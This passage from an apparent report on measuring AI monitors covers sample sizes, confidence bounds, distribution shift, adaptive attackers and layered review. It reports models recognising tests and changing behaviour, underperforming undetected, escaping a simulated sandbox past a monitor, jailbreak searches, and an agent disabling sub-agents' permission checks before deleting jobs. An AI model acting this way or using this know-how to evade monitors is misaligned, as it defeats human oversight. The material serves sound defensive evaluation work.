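Repeated attempts weaken the bound too. A monitor with 90% recall passes the 29-attack test about 5% of the time, but if the vendor runs five such tests on fresh attacks and reports the best, the chance of a perfect score is 21%. Even letting a monitor that misses one of the 29 attacks pass by catching all of 17 more raises the overall chance of passing to about 7%. The vendor should fix the number of cases and permitted misses before the test begins.

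### Aircraft inspection and medical tests

Aircraft engineers have dealt with this problem for decades, because they need to know how large a crack an inspection might miss. Their usual measure, a90/95, is the crack size that an inspection system finds at least 90% of the time, at 95% confidence. The US Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (MIL-HDBK-1823A, 2009) calls it a "de facto design criterion". The handbook is only guidance, and a contractor doesn't have to comply with it even if a contract cites it as a requirement.

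NASA also has a method that needs 29 flawed specimens. But testing 29 cracks of one size doesn't show how quickly detection worsens for smaller ones, so the Department of Defense prefers to plot detection probability against crack size. It recommends at least 60 flawed sites if the inspection returns only a hit or a miss, and at least 40 if it returns a signal strength. Most of the cracks should be of intermediate size, because those that inspectors always find or always miss add little information. Test designers tend to include too many large cracks, which are easier to make.

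A monitor vendor could similarly vary how much data an attacker steals, or how many harmless steps surround a harmful one. A claim that the monitor catches 90% of thefts above 100 megabytes would be more useful than a claim of 90% recall on an unspecified mix of thefts.

The handbook asks a manufacturer to report:

- the inspection system and its settings, the design of the experiment, and the result for every specimen
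- the detection curve with its 95% confidence bound, and the assumptions behind it
- how a90/95 changes with the decision threshold
- the estimated potential for false positives under each relevant set of test conditions
- whether the system met its specification and, if it failed, the likely reasons and possible remedies

It also warns against using only the best inspector. The manufacturer should pick inspectors at random from those who will do the work, and shouldn't change the process settings afterwards without another demonstration.

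The handbook sets a looser standard for false positives. It calls for at least three times as many unflawed sites as flawed ones, and at least 1,000 opportunities for a false alarm when the required rate is below 0.1%. By the rule of three, 1,000 opportunities without a false alarm show only that the rate is below about 0.3%. For the invented company, the difference between 0.1% and 0.3% is 2,000 false alarms a month.

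The FDA's guidance on diagnostic tests, also non-binding, focuses on what a manufacturer should disclose. It recommends reporting the full two-by-two table, and giving recall and specificity (one minus the false positive rate) as fractions and as percentages with two-sided 95% confidence intervals. The manufacturer should state how many people it planned to test, how many it tested, and how many it left out of the analysis. It should also break the results down by testing site and relevant patient group.

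In the FDA's worked example, a test detects 44 of 51 people with a condition and clears 168 of 169 without it. Its recall is 86.3% (interval 74.3% to 93.2%), and its false positive rate is 0.6% (interval 0.1% to 3.3%). If the invented company had only this evidence about a monitor, it would have to plan for about 1,000 to 33,000 false alarms a month.

Both precedents would improve most monitor specifications. The aircraft rule gives the buyer a pass mark, and the FDA's fractions and intervals let an outsider check whether the vendor has met it.

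### Zero false positives in 50 actions

*Parallax* reports a 0% false positive rate on 50 legitimate actions at the default setting, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5.8%. At that rate, an agent that takes ten legitimate actions would have a 45% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once, assuming errors are independent.

The stricter setting blocked 18 of the same 50 actions, and four of those blocks make the default setting's 0% look less secure. The other 14 came from a classifier trained to recognise prompt injection in text, which misjudged ordinary agent actions such as writing files or sending emails. The default setting skips this classifier for those types of action. The four came from a language model that evaluates commands in the same way under both settings. *Parallax* attributes them to random variation in the model's answers and warns that they may not recur.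 But the same variation could produce them in a rerun of the default setting, and if all four appeared, its false positive rate would be 8%.

The attack results are based on more cases. The default setting blocked 277 of 280 attacks (98.9%), and the stricter one blocked all 280. Blocking all of 280 independent attacks supports a claim of at least 98.9% recall. The evidence for individual kinds of attack is weaker because each has fewer cases. The stricter setting blocked all 25 attacks that spread through several agents, which shows at least 89% recall, and all five in the smallest category, which shows at least 55%.

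Even these bounds are too optimistic. Early tests exposed gaps in the system's rules, and its developer added rules to close them, including 17 patterns for detecting shell attacks, before obtaining the published results. A confidence bound is valid only if the test cases are new to the system. The developer would need to test the revised rules on new attacks to learn how well they work beyond the cases already used.

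### Repeats and variants of the same attack

Test attacks are expensive to write, so vendors have an incentive to reuse them. They can run each one several times or ask a language model for paraphrases. This adds many test cases but little evidence, because a monitor that catches one version will probably catch the others.

Aircraft inspectors are also tempted to count repeated tests as new cases, because cracked specimens are expensive too. The AFGROW DTD Handbook's *Sample Size Requirements* states that the sample size is the number of different cracks, and that inspecting 29 cracks twice doesn't make 58 trials. The Department of Defense compares the practice to estimating the share of red apples in a barrel by having five inspectors look at one apple. If all five agree that it is red, that shows how consistent the inspectors are, but adds no information about the barrel beyond what the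 first inspection gave.

Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies it to prompts generated from shared templates. If the n test cases come in groups of m related cases, then

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective number of cases = n / design effect

Here ρ is the intra-cluster correlation, which measures how similar the results are within a group. At ρ = 0 every case counts in full, and at ρ = 1 each group counts as a single case.

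Suppose a vendor writes 30 attacks and makes ten versions of each. The monitor catches all 300, and the vendor claims at least 99% recall. The real bound depends on ρ:

| ρ | Design effect | Effective number of cases | Approximate lower bound on recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 300 | 99.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 158 | 98.1% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 55 | 94.7% |
| 0.9 | 9.1 | 33 | 91.3% |
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 90.5% |

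The vendor can't estimate ρ from this test because every result was the same. Some misses would help, but often not enough for a reliable estimate. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that the usual corrections for clustering understate the uncertainty when there are few groups, and that a benchmark may draw on only two to ten sources. Without good evidence about ρ, a buyer should count distinct attacks. In this example, that means accepting a claim of 90% recall and rejecting a claim of 99%.

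Repeated judgments by a language model can be highly correlated. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models judged each answer ten times. On one benchmark, the correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 across models, so ten judgments gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. For the model with the lowest correlation, twenty judgments would raise this figure only from 1.81 to 1.89. A vendor who runs a language-model monitor ten times on each transcript therefore learns how consistent the monitor is, but gains little evidence about its recall on other transcripts.

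Prompts that look different can also be related. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) found that widely used benchmarks contain groups of dependent prompts, so counting every prompt as independent overstates the sample size. The copied texts in CASCADE's test records also made its sample seem larger than it was.

Reports sometimes mix the count of prompts with the count of responses. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Anthropic tested its Claude 2 model on 328 harmful prompts, sampled five responses to each, and found that four prompts had produced a harmful response. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. Dividing the four prompts by all 1,640 responses gives 0.24%, which is the rate per response only if each of the four produced exactly one harmful response. If all five responses to each were harmful, the rate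 per response is 1.2%. Users receive responses, so the rate per response matters to them, but the published count doesn't show where in this range it falls.

Harmless cases also come in groups. Thirty thousand sessions from one customer may contain the same few tasks repeated thousands of times, which would make them weak evidence of how often the monitor would interrupt a different customer. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), recommends explicit statistical models that can separate the sources of variation in test results. A buyer without a statistician can still ask for the number of customers, codebases and distinct attacks behind each rate.

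### When real attacks are rare

The invented company can measure its false positive rate quickly because it sees about 30,000 sessions a day, nearly all of them harmless. After a month it has about 1,000 false alarms, enough to place the rate between 0.094% and 0.106% if the false alarms are independent.

Recall is far harder to measure. At 20 harmful sessions a month, the company needs 15 months to collect 299 harmful sessions, even if it finds every one. If the monitor misses one, the company needs 473, which takes two years. A claim of 99.9% recall would take at least twelve and a half years to support. These times assume that the sessions are independent. If four attackers are behind the 20 sessions each month, the company gains only about four independent cases a month, and collecting 299 would take more than six years, by which time the company would probably have replaced both the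 monitor and the agents.

Reading unflagged sessions doesn't solve the problem. If reviewers read a random 10,000 of the 998,982 unflagged sessions and find no harm, the monitor could still have missed about 300 harmful sessions that month. It caught 18, so its recall could be as low as 6%. To bring the limit down to 20 misses, reviewers would have to read about 140,000 sessions. At 200 a month, that would take 58 years and still show only that recall was at least 47%.

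For rare events like these, the Poisson distribution gives a convenient interval that depends only on the number of events found. If reviewers find k events, the two-sided 95% interval for the expected number runs from

½ χ²(0.025; 2k) to ½ χ²(0.975; 2k + 2)

where χ²(q; d) is the point below which a share q of a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom lies. (For k = 0, the lower limit is zero.) Spreadsheets and statistical software can calculate it. For one event, the interval is 0.03 to 5.6. If the reviewers found one harmful session among the 10,000, anything from 3 to 560 misses that month would be plausible.

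The same formula applies to the company's monthly counts. If it confirms 18 harmful sessions in a month, the interval for the expected monthly number runs from about 11 to 28. A rise to 25 or a fall to 12 the next month could easily be chance, so a fall of that size isn't good evidence that a new safeguard worked. If the attacks come in waves, the true uncertainty is greater.

A claim of 99% recall on rare harm therefore has to be tested mostly on constructed attacks, and the buyer should require at least 299 distinct ones. If the contract sets the same target for each of five kinds of attack, the vendor needs 299 of each, or 1,495 in total. The result applies only to attacks like those in the test. How closely the test attacks resemble real ones is discussed in the next section, on adaptive attackers and changing traffic.

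The company can still use the few real attacks as a check. Suppose the monitor catches all 299 constructed attacks but misses 2 of 20 real ones that the company discovered by other means. A monitor with 99% recall would miss two or more of 20 independent attacks less than 2% of the time. The company should conclude that the constructed attacks were probably easier to detect than the real ones, and stop relying on the 99% figure.

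## Attackers who adapt and traffic that changes

A confidence bound accounts for chance in sampling the test cases, but it assumes that the monitor will be used on the same kinds of cases. Distribution shift is any difference between the test cases and the cases the monitor handles in use. It can arise because ordinary traffic changes, because attackers look for ways past the monitor, or because the monitored model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test.

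A company can't watch for all of these in the same way. When customers give agents new kinds of task, the false positive rate usually changes, and so does the flag count. The monitor in the running example raises about 1,018 flags a month. If the flags are independent, chance alone would rarely change that by more than about 60, so a month with 1,300 flags means that the traffic has changed. But if the attackers find a method that the monitor never flags, recall drops from 90% to zero while the count only falls from 1,018 to 1,000, which is within the normal monthly variation. A model that recognises tests is even harder to notice, because it distorts the test itself.

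### Google DeepMind's results by test set

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* shows how much a misuse monitor's error rates can vary between kinds of traffic. The researchers deliberately made every test set differ from the training data. For example, they trained on ordinary traffic from one Google product and tested on coding prompts from another. The training data included short prompts and multi-turn conversations, but not long prompts, known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) or attacks generated by an AI model (automated red teaming).

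The table compares the probe that the researchers selected for further study, an older design called an attention probe, and a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a monitor:

| Test set | Selected probe | Plain attention probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless cases wrongly flagged** | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
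| Short security questions | 6.7% | 10.1% | 14.1% |
| Multi-turn security conversations | 11.5% | 3.3% | 19.7% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Short attacks | 8.6% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks | 3.0% | 87.9% | 6.1% |
| Multi-turn attacks | 26.3% | 35.9% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Automated red teaming | 42.5% | 43.4% | 20.7% |

The plain attention probe misses 10% of short attacks and 88% of long ones, so a vendor who tested it only on short attacks could truthfully report 90% recall. This gap is also hard to see in the overall score. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* combines the error rates into one weighted average, which is 2.64% for the selected probe and 3.53% for the plain one, a difference of less than one percentage point.

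Also training the plain probe on long prompts cut its miss rate on long attacks to 1.3%, but made training cost 22 times as much. The probe still missed 29% of multi-turn attacks and 36% of red-teaming attacks. Another design missed no long attacks but wrongly flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts. The researchers concluded that no method was best across all the shifts.

A detector therefore has a different error rate for each kind of traffic, and any single figure depends on the mix used in testing. Suppose the invented company used the selected probe, and 1% of its harmless sessions were multi-turn conversations about security and the rest were ordinary short prompts. It would get about 8,100 false alarms a month. If it then signed up some security firms and the share rose to 3%, it would get about 10,200, even with the same probe and no attacks.

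The mix of attacks matters even more, because attackers choose it. The selected probe's recall would be 97.6% if every attack were a known jailbreak and 57.5% if every attack resembled those from automated red teaming. Attackers who learn which kind gets through will use more of it, so the company's recall should fall over time towards the figure in the worst row.

Some rows also rest on few cases. Every false positive rate for multi-turn security conversations is a multiple of 1/61, which suggests that the set contained 61 conversations and that the selected probe flagged seven. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be just over 20%. Buyers can often work out the sample size this way when a vendor publishes only percentages.

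A monitor's measured miss rate can vary widely even within one family of attacks. In AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers had generated them. At those two rates, the invented company would miss one harmful session every two years or four to five a month. AISI says that no one has yet solved the problem of showing that synthetic attacks represent the harm agents would do in deployment. For now, a vendor can describe how it generated its test attacks and report results for several methods, including the one with the highest miss rate.

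### How long attackers have to search

A table of error rates can include only attacks that someone has thought of. To find others, a developer can pay people to attack the monitor and record how much effort they need to evade it.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this kind on Anthropic's classifiers against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Testers looked for a single strategy to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. A strategy counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it worked on more than five of the eight, with answers at least half as detailed as those from an unprotected model.

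The final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic over one month, which would be 500 flags a month at the invented company. The paper compares this with 0.38% for the first published version, but its own rebuilt version of the older design flagged only 0.073%. Two intermediate systems flagged less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability. The intervals below use the Poisson formula from the section on test size:

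| System | Attempts | Vulnerabilities found | Per million attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| Single classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 to 32 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 3 to 21 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

The measured rate for the final system is less than a third of the previous generation's, but a true rate of 15 per million would be consistent with all four rows. If the oldest and newest systems were equally vulnerable, a split of the 14 vulnerabilities at least this favourable to the newest would occur about 15% of the time. Pooling the three newer systems gives 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, and the corresponding chance is about 4.5%. This is some evidence that the newer designs as a group are stronger than the old one, but almost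 no evidence about which of the three is best.

These intervals are also too narrow, because one tester may submit hundreds of variations on a single idea. In addition, Anthropic changed the bounty terms and the questions before testing the two-stage system, and the four systems did not all protect the same Claude model.

Finding one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is better read as a measure of the effort an attack takes than as a miss rate of 0.0005%, because most of the failed attempts were parts of a search, and an attacker who has found a strategy that works can use it again. By the same statistics, one find in 1,736 hours supports a claim, at 95% confidence, that testers like these need at least 366 hours on average for each vulnerability. The person who found this one took 30 hours. The full 1,736 hours is a week's work for 43 people, which a well-funded group could afford.

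The effort needed to find a jailbreak also depends on who is searching. No participant in the bounty programme found a strategy that made the two-stage system answer all eight questions in detail similar to an unprotected model's. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the system, with substantial effort and automated tools. A claim about search effort should therefore include the testers' skills and tools, what they knew about the monitor, and whether they could see when it flagged them.

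### Lessons from intrusion detection

Computer security researchers have already made most of these mistakes. In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), John McHugh criticised the designers of the simulated DARPA tests that Axelsson drew on for not showing that their harmless traffic resembled real traffic in the respects that cause false alarms, and for not justifying their mix of attacks. Matthew Mahoney and Philip Chan later found that one field in the tests' data packets took certain values only in attacks, so a detector could do well by reading that field, much as a rule based only on the wrappers did well on CASCADE's test records.

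In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson examined why so few organisations used the machine-learning detectors that researchers kept proposing. One reason they gave was that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding new kinds of attack. Network traffic was also far more varied than researchers assumed, errors had serious consequences, and operators couldn't tell what an alert meant. They advised researchers to narrow the task and work out why a detector succeeded or failed, rather than report only its score.

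Malware researchers then showed that shuffling files from several years together can make a classifier look better than it is, because it trains on malware from the future and is tested on malware from the past. In *TESSERACT* (2019), Feargus Pendlebury and colleagues put about 129,000 Android apps in date order, trained classifiers on the early ones and tested them on later ones. The classifiers performed well below what shuffled tests had suggested, and they got worse over time. For *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2022), Daniel Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three common pitfalls in every one. The most widespread were unrepresentative samples and the use of test information during training.

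The lesson about date order applies directly to AI monitors. A vendor should lock the monitor, then test it on attacks that people discovered afterwards. Attacks also need splitting by author, since one person's ideas resemble each other. Cunningham and colleagues did this for part of their work, by testing only on attacks from people whose attempts had never entered the training data. In the same experiments they chose how to weight two combined classifiers by looking at the test set, which is a mild case of one of Arp's pitfalls. (It probably mattered little, because equal weights did nearly as well.)

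McHugh's complaint about harmless traffic applies less to an AI developer, which can test on millions of real sessions, than to an outside vendor with no access to its customer's sessions. His complaint about attacks applies to both. Sommer and Paxson's worry about unreadable alerts is now a little less serious, because a language model can explain why it flagged a session, though the explanation may be wrong.

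### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a network attack in a recorded test, an AI agent may recognise that it is being tested. This is called evaluation awareness, and AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports that frontier models are getting better at it and adjusting their behaviour.

During automated behavioural audits, Anthropic looked inside its models for signs of evaluation awareness, the suspicion of being tested. This suspicion shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and criticises the company for disclosing little or nothing about how, or in which direction, the suspicion changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation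 awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models at OpenAI behaved worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real situations. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation did not significantly change the results, but telling it what the evaluation was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the results in opposite directions.

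A model's claim that it is in a simulation does not prove that it would have behaved well otherwise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the AISI incident in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

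Evaluation awareness, meaning an agent's suspicion that it is being tested, can raise or lower a sabotage monitor's measured recall. Suppose an agent carries out 100 test attacks and suspects a test in 40 of them. In the other 60, it hides its actions carefully and the monitor catches 42, or 70%. Recall in real use, where the agent suspects nothing, is also 70%. If suspicion makes the agent careless and the monitor catches all 40 of the attacks where it suspects a test, measured recall is 82%. If the agent instead writes that its victims are simulated, and the monitor treats this as true and catches only 16 of the 40, measured recall is 58%. The vendor should report recall separately for attacks with and without suspicion, although it can separate out only the suspicions it can detect.

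Testers also struggle to collect enough attacks. AISI tested whether models would continue a sabotage attempt that was already under way. Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, Opus 4.6 3% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never. At 3%, a tester would need about 10,000 runs to collect the 299 attacks that a claim of 99% recall requires, and with Opus 4.7 they might never collect enough. Testers therefore usually instruct a model to attack, but the model can deliberately attack poorly, which makes the monitor seem better than it is. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra, when prompted, can deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught, even by monitors built to detect this.

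More realistic tests should help, and AISI has built a tool that simulates real deployment environments for this purpose. According to *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), OpenAI tests its internal monitors on recorded incidents as well as simulated attacks, and audits current traffic. Recorded incidents at least contain misbehaviour that nobody requested, but there are few of them.

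A new model can also be harder to catch for reasons unrelated to tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) finds that several properties monitors rely on are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

One of AISI's experiments measured how often models could break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can do, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that in the least protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The figure for a newer model, which AISI identifies only by a code name, was 32%.

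The 45% covers only the runs in which Mythos 5.2 tried to escape. It refused in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor's miss rate on successful escapes must be at least 45%, because some of the remaining attempts may have failed for reasons unrelated to the monitor. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. Even so, a buyer who had relied on results from the earlier models would have badly overestimated the monitor's recall on this one, because recall on sabotage depends on the monitored model as well as the monitor.

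### Forms that a requirement can take

Because error rates vary by family of attack, a requirement can set a floor for each one, such as 90% recall on short attacks, long attacks and multi-turn attacks. This stops a vendor from offsetting poor recall on one family with high recall on an easier one. It also makes a monitor that meets every floor more likely to fail the test by bad luck. A monitor with a 50% chance of catching 29 out of 29 attacks in each family has only a 3% chance of doing so in all five families. If the test uses 61 attacks per family and allows two misses in each, a monitor with 99% recall passes all five about 89% of the time.

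A simpler requirement uses only the figure for the worst family, which is closer to what an attacker who searches for weaknesses will experience. When the test sets are small, chance makes the worst family look worse than it is. If a monitor has 90% recall on each of ten families and the vendor tests 30 attacks from each, the lowest measured recall will typically be a little over 80%. The buyer should write the list of families, since a vendor could otherwise merge a weak family into a strong one, and should keep at least one family secret from the vendor until the test.

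A minimum search effort covers attacks that aren't on any list. By the rule of three, testers who find no bypass in 1,500 hours support a claim that similar testers need at least 500 hours on average to find one. If they find one bypass, they need about 2,370 hours in total to support the same claim. The requirement should fix the hours in advance, because otherwise a vendor could stop the search while testers had still found nothing.

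All these figures become outdated, so they need an expiry date, which date-ordered testing can help set. Suppose a vendor stops updating its monitor in June and tests it each month on newly discovered attacks, and recall drops from 96% by about one percentage point a month. If the minimum acceptable recall is 90%, the June result should expire by December. A vendor without such a record has no evidence that its figures remain accurate, so a buyer could reasonably give them a short validity period, perhaps three months.

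Some events should trigger a new test before the expiry date:

| Event | What to retest |
|---|---|
| The developer updates the monitored model or changes how it reasons or stores memories | Recall on sabotage |
| The vendor changes the monitor's prompt, inputs or threshold | Everything |
| The company takes on new kinds of customer, or gives agents new tools or permissions | False positive rate, and recall on attacks that use the new tools |
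| The flag count moves further than chance would explain | False positive rate |
| Someone confirms a miss or reports a bypass | Recall on that family, and search effort |

The table includes memory because *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026) warns that future systems may store memories in formats that people can't read, or keep learning between sessions. A buyer may not hear about such changes. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers regularly publish a small set of indicators of how well others can follow a model's reasoning. Google DeepMind has already said that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its past models, though it still describes the model's reasoning as legible. A buyer could treat such a statement as a trigger.

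### Whether recall means anything against an adaptive attacker

Recall is an average over a set of attacks, and adaptive attackers don't draw from that set. They keep trying until something works and then repeat it, so the monitor's recall against them might be 90% on the first day and close to zero after they succeed. On this view, a vendor who quotes 99% recall has measured only how well the monitor handles attackers who don't adapt. The Gemini researchers come close to conceding this when they say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. They also cite work arguing that doing so is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible.

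One argument for measuring recall is that searching for a bypass takes effort, so some attackers will give up or never adapt. A monitor's recall on known attacks is a fair estimate of the share of these attackers it stops. A bypass may also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions under two bypass methods, and it fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. They were not reassured, because the gap suggests that attackers could find a method that reduces accuracy less.

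Failed attempts can also expose the attacker. If reviewers at the invented company read 200 of its 1,018 alerts at random, an attempt with a 90% chance of being flagged has about an 18% chance of reaching a reviewer. After five independent attempts, the chance that a reviewer has seen at least one is 62%. This protection is weaker if the attacker can open new accounts or practise on a copy of the monitor. Running the monitor offline strengthens it, because the attacker then gets no immediate sign of which attempts passed. A sabotaging agent may have only one session to experiment in, although the agents in the AISI incident left messages that later agents used.

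The argument for recall seems right about most attackers but wrong about the most dangerous ones. A monitor needs high recall on known attacks, because otherwise attackers can evade it without adapting. But that recall is closer to an upper limit on how well the monitor will do in use than to a forecast. If half of the invented company's 20 harmful sessions came from people with a working bypass, its monitor would catch 9 instead of 18, and its measured recall on the old test set would still be 90%. The company should plan for the lower number and limit how much damage a session can do before anyone notices it.

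## Layered monitors and human reviewers

An offline monitor prevents harm only if the company runs it on the relevant traffic, the monitor flags the harmful session, any later filter keeps the flag, a reviewer recognises the harm, and someone responds in time. End-to-end recall is the share of harmful sessions for which all of these steps succeed.

Suppose the invented company monitors 95% of its harmful sessions. Its monitor flags 90% of those, an automated filter keeps 90% of the real flags, and reviewers recognise 80% of the harmful sessions they read:

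| Step | Rate | Harmful sessions left |
|---|---|---|
| All harmful sessions | | 20 |
| Monitored | 95% | 19 |
| Flagged | 90% | 17.1 |
| Kept by the filter | 90% | 15.4 |
| Recognised by a reviewer | 80% | 12.3 |

End-to-end recall is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 62%, even if every response comes in time. The company misses nearly eight harmful sessions a month, though a reader who saw only the monitor's 90% recall would expect it to miss two.

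Multiplying the rates is correct only if each one is measured on the sessions that reach that step. The reviewers' 80%, for instance, has to be measured on harmful sessions that the monitor flagged and the filter kept. Those are probably more blatant than the rest, so testing reviewers on all harmful sessions would give the wrong rate.

### Coverage

The 95% in the example is a share of harmful sessions, which can be very different from the share of traffic. If the company monitors 95% of its traffic but half the harmful sessions are in the other 5%, end-to-end recall drops to 32%.

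Anthropic monitors some types of internal traffic much more than others. According to rud.is, the company's August 2026 risk report describes one monitor that reads all the extended reasoning from common agent software. Another reads 25% of the impactful tool calls from common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic involving tools, and 0.02% of the rest. The cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. At that rate, even a perfect monitor would catch one harmful session in 500, and an attack would have to span about 350 sessions for the monitor to have a 50% chance of reading at least one.

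Some activity isn't monitored at all. In another case from the same report, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, and the company neither logged nor monitored that employee's AI use. Because of old instructions, the agent started sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many jobs. People found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to check this against.

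A gap in coverage can also go unnoticed if whatever turns off the monitor also turns off its logs. On Anthropic's human feedback platforms, the setting that switched off the biological-weapons classifiers also switched off the logging of their flags. Anthropic later ran a different classifier over the transcripts it had kept, and found no concerning misuse in the 62 flagged transcripts that weren't from deliberate testing. A company can look for such gaps by comparing the number of sessions its monitor read with a count from an independent source, such as billing records.

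### Cascades

In a cascade, a monitor that uses little compute checks all the traffic, and a more accurate one that uses more compute checks only what the first monitor flags. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts for security incidents worked this way.

For the invented company, a second stage helps mainly by saving reviewers' time. With 95% coverage, the monitor raises about 950 false alarms and 17 real ones. Without a filter, reviewers who read a random 200 of these alerts would recognise about three harmful sessions, for an end-to-end recall of 14%. If a filter discards 95% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real ones, only about 63 alerts remain. The reviewers can read them all and recognise 12 harmful sessions, which more than quadruples end-to-end recall even though the filter discards one or two real alerts.

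But a later stage can't recover a session that an earlier stage missed, so the first stage usually needs a lower threshold than it would alone. Under the normal model, the invented monitor has 99.7% recall at a 5% false positive rate. With a second stage that keeps 90% of real alerts, combined recall would be 90%, compared with 81% at the original threshold. But to fit the alert budget, the second stage would have to discard 99.6% of the false alarms instead of 82%.

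If two monitors have recalls r₁ and r₂ and false positive rates f₁ and f₂, and their errors are independent, the combined rates are:

| Rule | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both must flag | r₁ r₂ | f₁ f₂ |
| Either may flag | 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) | 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) |

Two independent monitors like the invented company's would have 81% recall and one false alarm a month if both must flag, as in a cascade, or 99% recall and about 2,000 false alarms a month if either may flag.

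### Overlapping misses

Errors are seldom independent, because the same sessions tend to fool both monitors. If the monitors miss shares m₁ and m₂ of harmful sessions, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

m₁ m₂ + ρ √(m₁ (1 − m₁) m₂ (1 − m₂))

The table applies this to two monitors that each have 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, and assumes the same correlation between their false alarms:

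| Correlation | Missed by both | Recall, either may flag | Recall, both must flag | False alarms a month, either may flag | False alarms a month, both must flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 99% | 81% | 1,999 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 94.5% | 85.5% | 1,500 | 500 |
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 90% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If the monitors' errors have a correlation of 1, both monitors fail on the same cases and the second adds nothing. Overlapping errors improve recall when both monitors must flag a case, but they also remove most of the benefit of a cascade, because the second stage keeps the first stage's false alarms.

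Two monitors can miss many of the same attacks even if they have nothing in common. Suppose 80% of attacks are obvious and both monitors always catch them, while each monitor misses half of the subtle 20%. Each then misses 10% of all attacks. Even if their misses among the subtle attacks are independent, both miss a quarter of those, or 5% of all attacks. That is five times the 1% given by multiplying their overall miss rates.

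Monitors built on similar models probably miss more of the same cases. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety research group Apollo Research, warns that AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they oversee. Anthropic's two offline monitors and the agents they check are all Claude models. A second monitor is likely to catch more of what the first misses if it uses different evidence, such as network logs that the agent can't edit.

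To measure the overlap, a developer has to run both monitors on the same harmful cases, including those that the first monitor passed and the second would normally never see. If each monitor misses 20 of 200 attacks and their misses are independent, both should miss about two of the same attacks. If both miss 11 of the same attacks, the joint miss rate is 5.5% and the correlation between their misses is 0.5. With only 200 attacks, the true joint rate could plausibly be as high as 9%. The developer should also repeat the count for each family of attack, since two monitors may catch each other's misses in one family but miss the same attacks in another.

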